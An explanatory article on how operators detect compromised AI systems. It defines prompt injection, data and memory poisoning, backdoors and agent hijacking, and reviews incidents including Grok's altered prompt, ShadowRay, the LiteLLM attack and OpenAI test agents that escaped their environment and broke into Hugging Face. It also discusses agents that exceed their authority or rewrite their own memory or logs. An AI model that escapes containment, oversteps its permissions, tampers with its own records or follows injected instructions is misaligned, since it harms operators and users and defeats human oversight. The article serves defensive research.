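# Detecting whether deployed AI systems have been compromised

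## What a compromised AI system is

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a text or a decision. It is deployed once customers, employees or other programs rely on it. Attackers can interfere with a deployed AI system as they can with any other software, and most research on AI security is about how they might do so. A smaller field, the detection of compromise, is about how the organisation that runs the system (its operator) would find out that an attack has worked.

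Operators can struggle to tell that an attacker has changed an AI system, because it keeps answering and most of its answers may be right. With ordinary software, an engineer who suspects a fault can feed the program the same input, get the same bad output and trace it to a line of code. Microsoft warns in its incident response guidance that this method breaks down with AI. The same prompt may produce something different tomorrow, because the cause of a bad answer lies in a probability distribution. A strange answer, or a normal one on the second try, is therefore weak evidence of whether the system has been attacked. Inspecting the finished model may not reveal an attack either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that material planted in the training data can bias a model's outputs without leaving an obvious trace, whereas security tools can flag a change to program code.

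IBM's *13% of Organizations Reported Breaches of AI Models or Applications* (2025), which announces the company's yearly survey on data breaches, reports that 8% of organisations could not tell whether attackers had compromised their AI models or applications, and another 13% reported such a breach. A year later, the share reporting a breach aimed at AI had passed 20%, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). These figures do not measure how common such breaches are, because the 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had all suffered a breach of some kind and an operator can only report what it has found. IBM also sponsors the survey.

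### The parts of a deployed system

The model that people mean by "an AI" is one of several components in an AI system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the targets of attack into learned models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. A finer division is more useful for systems built on large language models, which generate text. For example, an insurer might run an assistant that reads claims, looks up policies and writes to customers.

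The assistant's model learned from training data, a vast collection of text. Data poisoning means planting material in that data, or in reference data that the system consults later, to change what the model does. Developers gather much of their text from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to poison it without access to the developer's own computers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that attackers can target these public sources.

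A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. An intruder who gains access to the weights can steal a copy or alter them to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An outsider can still try model extraction, which means copying the model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries.

Serving software loads the model's weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. It depends on libraries that other people maintain, and the typical attack puts malicious code into one of them. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The installer gave the public copy priority, and that copy then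 sent user names, system settings and private files to the attackers. Model files can also carry malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that exploited a file format that can run code when loaded.

An attacker can also compromise a system through what the model reads while it works. The software places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before each conversation, so anyone who can edit it can change how the assistant treats every customer. Retrieved documents are policies, emails or web pages that the software looks up and adds to the model's input. They are a common route for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. For example, a claim form might contain an order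 to approve the claim, written in white on a white background. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Stored memory consists of notes that the system keeps from one conversation to use in later ones. An attacker who inserts a false note (memory poisoning) can influence conversations they take no part in.

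If the assistant can also send the emails and change the policy records, it is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. The main attack on tools is hijacking, in which injected instructions cause the agent to use its tools for the attacker.

An AI system also depends on ordinary computers, cloud accounts and passwords, which attackers break into by ordinary means. Among IBM's respondents in 2026, the most common ways in were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and wrongly configured cloud services, each accounting for 27% of the breaches aimed at AI. An ordinary flaw can also be the first step towards the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a conventional code-injection bug that lets an attacker manipulate a model's inputs and so carry out a prompt injection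 that reaches other users. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on an AI system as a series of phases. Poisoning the data or doctoring an input comes in the middle, after the attacker has found out about the system and gained access to it. An operator may therefore catch an attack on its AI during a phase that doesn't involve the AI itself.

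### Prevention, detection and recovery

Security teams divide their work into prevention, detection and recovery, and Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection* starts from the same three measures. Prevention keeps the attacker out or makes the attack fail, for example by filtering training data or limiting who may edit the system prompt. Detection establishes that an attack is under way or has succeeded. Recovery returns the system to a state the operator has reason to trust.

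How to recover a compromised AI system depends heavily on what detection has found. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions isolating the affected machines or going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) known to be safe. Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* mentions another option, rebuilding the vector database (the index a system uses to find documents to retrieve). Restoring the weights won't remove a false instruction from memory, and wiping the memory won't remove a backdoor from the weights, so it makes sense that Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) has separate response plans for poisoned training data, prompt injection, memory injection and poisoned retrieval. For power grids and other critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) asks responders to investigate prompts, outputs, tool permissions and even decision authority,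 as well as models and data.

To pick a safe checkpoint, the operator also needs to know roughly when the compromise began, because a checkpoint saved after the attack will also be compromised. Security teams call the time between a compromise and its discovery the dwell time.

Detection relies on telemetry, the records that a running system produces about its inputs, outputs, actions and internal state. In larger organisations, a security operations centre watches the telemetry and investigates alarms. Its staff look for indicators of compromise, which are observable traces that suggest a compromise has occurred, such as a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or a pattern of actions. A detector must catch attacks without flagging harmless events. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Its precision is the share of its alarms that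 are real attacks, which depends on the base rate, the share of all monitored events that are real attacks. When attacks are very rare, even a detector that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms. Detection is also harder against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid it.

### Vulnerability, attack and compromise

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts an international standard's definition of an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal something of value, or to access or use it without authorisation. Under this definition, a failed attempt is still an attack. A successful attack achieves what the attacker wanted. A compromise is a state in which an unauthorised party has altered, taken control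 of or stolen part of a system.

The insurer can illustrate all four. Suppose it also uses a model to estimate repair costs from photographs, and the model has a vulnerability: a certain faint pattern in a photograph makes its estimate too high. If a claimant submits a photograph with this pattern, but the upload page compresses the file and destroys the pattern, that is an attempted attack. If the next photograph gets through with the pattern intact and the insurer pays too much, the attack has succeeded, but the model is unchanged and its estimate for the next honest claimant will be unaffected. The system is compromised if an accomplice then enters the insurer's network and replaces the model's weights with a doctored copy.

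Counting vulnerabilities will not give the number of compromises. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) observe in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that one vulnerability may lead to several incidents and that one incident may need several vulnerabilities. Repairing a vulnerability also does not undo a compromise, so the insurer can fix the vulnerability in its network and still be running the accomplice's weights.

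In much of the literature, the term "incident" implies harm. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that harm, rather than compromise, triggers this duty. A compromise that has not yet caused harm can therefore be missing from official records even if the operator knows about it.

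### Four axes

An operator can apply the definition to a suspected case by asking which part of the system the attacker reached, whether the effect outlasts one session, whether anyone with authority approved the change, and what the system lost.

The compromised part is usually one of those described above, but the problem is not always in a single component. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that in an agent that combines several models and tools, each piece may perform as expected while the weakness arises from the way they interact. The operator then has to examine the messages and permissions that pass between components, because inspecting any one component would reveal nothing wrong.

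A prompt injection may end with the session or persist beyond it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which treats such injections as a kind of malware, distinguishes two ways they persist. Malicious text may sit in a document, an email or a calendar invitation and take effect whenever the system retrieves it, or it may sit in the application's long-term memory and influence every later interaction. Without either, the attacker has to inject the instructions each time. A short attack is less damaging in that it doesn't persist, but it is harder to investigate because the manipulated input may disappear with the session unless the system has recorded it. Ending the session also doesn't undo what the agent did, such as sending a file to a stranger.

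An administrator may have access to the system prompt without having the authority to change it. An agent may also carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user who has logged in correctly. Pustozerova and colleagues say that whether this is a security incident depends on which threats the operator meant to defend against. Whether a system has been compromised is therefore unclear unless someone has specified beforehand who may change each part of it and for what purposes an agent may act.

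A compromised system's losses fall under the traditional headings of information security, which Banerjee and Aarne apply to AI. Confidentiality is the secrecy of the weights, training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs, and theft of the weights destroys it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the data or the infrastructure. A backdoor violates integrity, whether the attacker wants to degrade the model (sabotage) or make it serve the attacker's own purposes (subversion). Availability means that people can use the service when they need it. An attacker who floods the service with requests until it stops responding takes away availability without altering, controlling or stealing any part of the system, so the attack succeeds but doesn't compromise the system. Deleting the weights also takes away availability, but it is both a successful attack and a compromise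 because it alters the system.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to nine cases.

| Case | Part affected | Outlasts the session? | Authorised? | What the system lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot out of its rules | One conversation | No | Use yes, evasion of the rules no | None of the three, unless secrets leak | Successful attack, no compromise |
| An altered image fools a classifier but leaves it unchanged | One output | No | No | Integrity of that output | Successful attack, no compromise |
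| Injected instructions hijack an agent for one session | Control of the tools | No, though its actions may | No | Integrity, often confidentiality | Compromise, short-lived |
| The same agent saves a false instruction in memory | Stored memory | Yes | No | Integrity | Compromise |
| A backdoor has never fired | Weights | Yes | No | Integrity | Compromise, dormant |
| A thief copies the weights and behaviour stays the same | Weights | Yes | No | Confidentiality | Compromise |
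| An employee edits the system prompt without approval | System prompt | Yes, until someone reverses it | Access yes, approval no | Integrity | Compromise |
| Drift | Inputs or performance | Yes | Nobody made a change | Accuracy | No compromise |
| An agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved | The agent's actions | Varies | No | Often something in another system | No compromise of the agent, perhaps one of the system it entered |

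Jailbreaking, or talking a chatbot out of its rules, doesn't fit well into the traditional security categories. Vassilev and colleagues put it in a separate category, misuse enablement, for attacks that get around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak gets past the operator's rules but leaves the chatbot unchanged for the next user. The effects go beyond that user's conversation if the user then reaches other customers' data or directs tools that the operator never meant customers to control.

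The distinction between the altered image and the hijacked agent is the narrowest in the table. In both cases the attacker works only through the input and leaves the weights unchanged, but the two differ in the authority the attacker gains. Someone who submits a doctored image gets a wrong answer about that image. Someone who hijacks the insurer's agent can read mail and change records with the insurer's permissions, and so controls part of the system until the session ends. A critic could object that an attacker who chooses exactly which wrong answer a classifier gives controls the classifier just as much. This objection has some force when the answer opens a door or releases a payment, although the attacker then arguably controls the door or the payment rather than the classifier.

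Dormant backdoors and stolen weights change nothing the operator can see in everyday use. If the backdoor was already in the model when the operator obtained it from a supplier, comparing today's behaviour with last month's will not reveal it, because the system was compromised from the first day. Theft doesn't change the model's answers, so any evidence of it will be in the records of who read or copied the files.

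In 2025, xAI reported an unauthorised edit by an employee to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Because employees can compromise a system too, the definition refers to an unauthorised party rather than an outsider.

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or performance that no attacker caused. The insurer's estimator, for example, may grow less accurate because cars change. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their catalogue, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise confines security to intentional attacks. Bieringer and colleagues also require an attacker, but their definition of an incident does not mention one. Because they take integrity to mean accuracy and completeness, the definition's wording would cover drift that hurts somebody. An operator who sees accuracy fall does not yet know whether the cause is drift or slow poisoning, and will have to investigate both.

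When an agent oversteps its authority, the cause can again be hard to identify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists prompt injection among the contextual causes of an incident and misunderstanding a user's request among the cognitive ones, and the resulting actions could look identical in a log. If there is no attacker, the agent is faulty, not compromised, but the owners of an external system it enters may still see it as an intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to such systems.

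### Narrower and wider definitions

Security bodies define "compromise" differently. NIST's glossary entry for the term collects nine definitions from different official documents. One describes it as "a judgment, based on the preponderance of the evidence". Under that definition, a system is not compromised until someone has weighed the evidence, so a compromise cannot go unnoticed. Research on detection has to assume instead that a system can be compromised before its operator learns of it, because dwell time is measured from the compromise to its discovery.

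A narrower definition that required a lasting change would exclude an attack that hijacked an agent for ten minutes and emptied a mailbox, although it would make the defender's task much simpler, since they would only need to compare each stored part of the system with an approved copy. A definition that required harm, as Bieringer and colleagues do for incidents, would exclude dormant backdoors. It would probably still include stolen weights, because their list of harms includes breaches of intellectual property law. Requiring harm is reasonable when compiling statistics, because harm is easier to verify than intrusion, but it is a poor guide for operators, because the best time to find a backdoor is before anyone has used it.

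Wider definitions are also in official use. NIST's *AI Incident Response* takes its working definition from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US government and industry. It covers any event that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected with it. Its examples include adversarial inputs, so the altered image would count. Some of the definitions in NIST's glossary cover unintentional disclosure, and one covers cases in which a loss "may have occurred". The verb "compromise" can even mean reducing people's trust in a key, a system or a device. Several of these definitions come from guidance on cryptographic keys, where acting on suspicion makes sense because a new key costs almost nothing. A large model is expensive to retrain, so an operator who treated every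 suspicion as a compromise could not keep the system running for long.

The definition adopted here does not settle whether model extraction is a compromise. The attacker uses a channel open to every customer and takes no files, but ends up with a different model that performs about as well, according to Vassilev and colleagues. If the system includes the model's abilities, this is theft and therefore a compromise. If it includes only the model's weights, extraction is closer to a breach of the terms of use. In either case, the operator has to monitor query patterns.

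The other open case is an AI system that tampers with itself. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among those who might attack a model's integrity, along with nation-states, insiders and terrorists. An agent that only does more than its operator allowed has not altered its own system. One that rewrote its own memory, weights or logs without permission would fit the definition, if an agent can be a "party". Its operator could establish this only from records the agent couldn't edit.

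## How known compromises came to light

In four well-documented compromises of AI systems, the first known warning came from outside the operator. Users spotted a change to xAI's chatbot Grok, outside researchers reported malicious code in Amazon's coding assistant, a security company found hijacked computing clusters, and an engineer discovered a malicious release of the software library LiteLLM after their computer crashed.

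### Two altered prompts

On 14 May 2025, Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The odd replies continued for a few hours. xAI later explained that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed the change.

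The compromise was short because anyone on X could see its effects. xAI described an investigation but didn't mention an internal alarm. If the edit had changed only Grok's answers about one company's shares, most conversations would have stayed normal and users would have had little reason to complain. According to IT-Online, xAI has since begun publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public can review every change. This helps only if Grok is running the published prompt.

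The other altered prompt was in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that programmers can install as an extension to their code editor. An attacker added code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0, which shipped to customers. The code was meant to give the assistant a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from running.

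AWS has given two accounts of how the compromise of its Amazon Q Developer extension was discovered. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), first published on 23 July, said that outside security researchers had reported an attempted change to the code. Two days later, AWS rewrote the bulletin to say that its own investigation had traced the cause to an access token with wider permissions than it should have had. Both accounts of the discovery may be true, since outsiders could have reported the change before AWS found out how the attacker had made it. The second version also admitted that the change had gone beyond an attempt and that the code had reached customers.

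The attack on AWS's AI coding tool seems to have begun on 13 July. CyberInsider takes this date from the security researcher Michael Bargury, who reconstructed the timeline from public GitHub logs. AWS published its bulletin ten days later, shortly after 404 Media broke the story, according to CyberInsider. The compromise therefore went unnoticed for at most ten days. AWS may have known sooner, but its bulletins don't give the date it found out. McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that the company was slow to tell customers.

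### Hijacked Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Anyone who can reach a cluster's dashboard can run commands on it without logging in. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature because it expects users to keep their clusters on closed networks. Many users put the dashboard on the open internet anyway. Many scanning tools ignored the issue because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability.

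In March 2024 the security software vendor Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using these dashboards to take over clusters. *ShadowRay* describes hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which let an intruder run commands remotely. The attackers had stolen password hashes and could also reach database credentials and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Oligo says they could have stolen or tampered with models too, but it doesn't report finding a model that they had changed.

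The oldest reverse shell that Oligo found dated from 5 September 2023, and the first miner from 21 February 2024. Oligo concludes that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months. Its dates allow slightly less, because *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks, also places the campaign between September 2023 and March 2024. Machines that attackers entered in February had been compromised for a much shorter time.

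Operators could have found much of the evidence themselves. Ray's dashboard lists past jobs, and on some clusters the list included the command the attackers had used to read the password file. Other traces were harder to recognise. The attackers encoded some of their commands, and one of their scripts evaded all 59 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-checking service. Oligo could investigate partly because the dashboards were open to everyone. It could not have inspected a cluster behind a firewall in the same way if an intruder had entered with a stolen password.

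*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that Oligo identified a new campaign against Ray in early November 2025 that may have started in September 2024. These attackers took more care to hide than the earlier group, limiting processor use to about 60% and naming their programs after ordinary system processes. On one cluster, the dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of their memory.

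Lumelsky and Elbaz also count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. That figure includes honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers), and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the other servers as vulnerable or compromised, so it isn't a count of victims. GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had a replacement on GitHub. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers have since exploited a different flaw in Ray, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026.

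### LiteLLM and the TeamPCP attacks

LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, Python's public package index. Researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign had already hit several other targets, including the security scanner Trivy and the security company Checkmarx. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code, and they believe the attacker obtained their publishing credentials that way. The campaign reached Telnyx, a library for telephone services, on 27 March.

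The malware searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and private keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recounts how one of the company's engineers discovered it by accident while using a coding tool whose plug-in had installed LiteLLM without being asked to. The malware ran every time Python started, and it started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the machine crashed. The engineer investigated, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. When users discussed the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, someone using the owner's account closed the thread and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages, so anyone relying on that page for a warning could have missed it.

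Somebody might well have found the malware without the crash, since PyPI received 13 reports from users and outside researchers regularly scan new packages on its behalf. How much longer that would have taken is unknown. Trend Micro, which sells security software, goes further than this evidence when it argues in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* that the attackers would still be stealing secrets unnoticed if they had written better code.

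The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, of which 1 hour and 19 minutes passed before anyone reported the malware. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index, and LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine before the first report. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, say that PyPI and the LiteLLM team had deleted the packages by then.

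Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, but there may have been fewer victims, since one company's automated systems may download a package many times a day. In August 2026 the security vendor Corgea (2026) relayed reports that the attack had exposed about 434,000 software pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. This estimate includes more pipelines than there were downloads, so readers can't treat it as a count of infections without knowing how its compilers defined exposure.

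PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes measures how long the malware was available to download, but a victim's dwell time runs from installation until that victim discovers the malware. Quarantining a package does not remove it from computers that already have it, and stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them.

LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to help with the investigation. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which summarises Mandiant's 2026 report on AI risk, TeamPCP stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. The group also used prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models, so it was attacking tools that defenders might use to find it.

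The same report includes a test in which Mandiant's staff got a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to an outside GitHub account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so a check on the destination alone would have raised no alarm. In another case, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. No attacker was involved, but the bill alone could not have ruled out a hijacking.

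### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

An intrusion can also be slow to discover when the intruder is the operator's own agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, with no outside attacker directing them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

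*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out what followed. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, unaware that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its internal store of software packages and began to revoke the affected credentials. Some belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then, eleven days after the first recorded action, that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

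Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were earlier hints. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had a working detector but was not using it where it was needed. The outside review doesn't resolve the matter, because OpenAI asked the two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes both the earlier weeks and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents.

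### Dates and dwell times

The table gives the longest dwell time that the evidence supports where the exact one is unknown.

| Case | Began | Came to light | Dwell time | Who noticed first | Did the operator's own monitoring raise the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Hours | Users of X | None reported |
| Amazon Q extension | 13 July 2025 | By 23 July 2025 | Up to 10 days | Outside researchers, in AWS's first account | Unclear, as AWS's accounts differ |
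| Ray clusters, first campaign | 5 September 2023 (oldest trace) | March 2024 | Up to almost 7 months | Oligo Security | None reported |
| Ray clusters, later campaign | Possibly September 2024 | Early November 2025 | Up to about 14 months | Oligo Security | None reported |
| LiteLLM packages | 24 March 2026 | Same day | 1 h 19 min to the first report, 2 h 32 min to quarantine | FutureSearch | None reported |
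| Telnyx packages | 27 March 2026 | Same day | 1 h 45 min to the first report, 3 h 42 min to quarantine | People reporting to PyPI | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face (no outside attacker) | 9 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (disclosed), 20 July (OpenAI understood) | Up to 7 days for Hugging Face, 11 for OpenAI | Hugging Face | Yes at Hugging Face, not in time at OpenAI |

### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

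Organisations also take days or weeks to notice ordinary break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and puts the median time from intrusion to detection at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker told them 44% of the time, because ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to be paid.

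The AI compromises went undetected for periods ranging from hours to more than a year, and there are too few of them for a median to be informative. Hugging Face is the only operator in the table that clearly caught the intruder itself, whereas about half of the organisations in Mandiant's report did. Intrusions tend to be discovered later when outsiders find them. The median was 25 days when an outsider reported the intrusion and nine when the organisation found it itself, according to a summary of the Mandiant report on longform.social.

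Mandiant's median for espionage, 122 days, is a better guide to thefts of model weights than the overall median, because a thief who wants to use or study a model has no reason to demand a ransom. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they have already deleted the record of how it began.

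In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". He is discussing attackers who use AI, so his statement is not evidence that attacks on AI systems are rare.

Surveys may understate how often operators miss a compromise. In 2025, 8% of organisations told IBM they didn't know whether their AI systems had been compromised, but others that keep no records of what their models do may have honestly answered that they had no breach. IBM also sells security software and consulting, so it benefits when customers worry about this.

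### The cases that nobody has found

Dwell times look shorter than they are because the statistics include only compromises that somebody has discovered. Suppose attackers compromise ten systems on 1 January, and operators discover four within a day and the other six after 400 days. An analyst who counts the known cases at the end of March will find four, with a median dwell time of one day, but the median for all ten is 400 days. For the same reason, a rising median can be a sign that the industry is getting better at finding old intrusions, since each one adds a long dwell time to the statistics.

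The known cases also had unusually visible symptoms. Grok's answers were public. According to CyberInsider, the person who altered Amazon Q claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", and so had a reason to want publicity. The Ray clusters had open dashboards, and LiteLLM's malware crashed computers. A more careful attacker could have avoided most of these signals. The second Ray campaign, whose attackers tried to hide, may have lasted about twice as long as the first, although its starting date is uncertain.

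Publicity can also bias the sample in the opposite direction. An operator that catches a compromise before customers notice may never announce it, whereas journalists and security companies publish what they find, and the companies gain customers by doing so. Public cases therefore probably exaggerate how often outsiders make the discovery. Mandiant's figures partly correct for this because its investigators also see incidents that never become public, but its clients already knew or suspected that something was wrong.

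The cases show that attackers can control AI infrastructure for months without the operator noticing, even when the evidence is in the operator's own records. They can't be used to estimate how common this is or what share of compromises operators catch. They are also weak evidence about attacks on models themselves. No investigator reported finding a backdoor in a model's weights, but a dormant one would not have produced strange public answers, an entry in a list of jobs or a crash.

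## Why research has concentrated on vulnerabilities

The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection, at the University of Oxford, is based on the claim that much research goes into preventing attacks on AI systems, mostly by finding and removing vulnerabilities, but "there are no specific methods to detect when such systems have been compromised". According to Oxford Martin School, which funds the programme, organisations that use AI therefore can't fully apply standard cybersecurity practice. Sadie Creese, the programme's director, went further in the school's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024), saying that "we have no means to detect threats compromising the AI systems".

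The programme aims to build a tool that continuously monitors AI systems for signs of compromise. Its first objective is to learn how to measure threatening activity, how that activity differs between types of model and the organisations using them, and how the accuracy of detection varies. Its second is to create a database of "attack-response information", covering a range of cyberattacks and models, that researchers can use to test detectors. Steve Roberts, also named as director, says the monitoring should cover every point of the AI lifecycle, in *Oxford Engineers to contribute to two new Oxford Martin programmes*, an announcement by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

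The programme doesn't appear to have published a tool, database or paper on detection yet. A job advert copied by the recruitment site Jobijoba sought a researcher to build a test framework with a library of target models and training datasets. The post was due to end on 31 August 2026. GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity*, a page from the Oxford cybersecurity centre where Creese works, lists one affiliated project, a measure of how prepared a country is for AI security. The programme may not have published its results yet, or its researchers may have published them without mentioning the programme.

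Nobody appears to have counted how many AI security papers or official guidance documents deal with prevention, detection or recovery, so the imbalance that the Oxford researchers describe is unmeasured. There are counts of attacks, but these are sorted by target. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 500 attacks, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% deployment. The case for an imbalance depends on the impressions of people in the field, such as Eykholt and colleagues, who see only "a trickle of recent work" on defences that track a user's queries over time.

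Research may have concentrated on vulnerabilities partly because researchers can demonstrate them in a laboratory, whereas they have to observe a compromise in someone's live system. Publication, benchmarks and bug bounties may also reward new attacks. Operators hold the logs and seldom share them, and machine-learning teams may keep their records apart from those of security teams. Researchers may also have too few confirmed attacks to learn from.

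### Laboratory attacks

It is easy to show that a model is vulnerable. Eykholt and colleagues trained an image classifier on a public dataset of small images and attacked it with two published methods, using free software. Both methods succeeded in all 100 trials. An attacker with access to the model's internals needed about seven queries on average. An attacker who could see only the model's outputs needed about 63, or 72 if the model had received training meant to make it resist attacks.

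To study a real compromise, a researcher needs the system that the attacker entered, records from before and after, and the operator's permission. Researchers can still study detection in a laboratory by attacking their own models and checking whether a detector detects the attack. Eykholt and colleagues did this with three detectors. They had no data from ordinary use to compare the attacks with, so they used pictures and speech from public datasets in place of customers' queries. The difficulty of observing live systems is therefore a better explanation for why detectors are hard to validate than for why researchers would not build them.

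Access to real systems would not necessarily shift attention to detection either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that changing a few bytes in a file can make a classifier misidentify the file's type, which can undermine the larger security system that relies on the classifier. The paper recommends that other researchers stop attacking hypothetical systems and instead find real ones and look for attacks on them that cause specific harm. Following this advice would produce more realistic research on vulnerabilities.

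### What reviewers and companies reward

Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers judge defences much more strictly than attacks. A new defence has to withstand existing attacks and seem likely to withstand future ones. Reviewers who suspect its designers haven't tested it enough tend to reject it, even without evidence of a flaw, and the designers rarely have time to run more tests during the review. An attack only has to work under assumptions reviewers find reasonable.

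Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a paper from a 2023 security conference about a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who hides one improper request among others that look normal. The paper assumes that this person can see the detection model's internals, though a hospital would presumably leave the model to its IT staff. Even in the version where the attacker knows only part of the access logs, they need to know roughly 24,700 of the 82,500 requests made in a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140.

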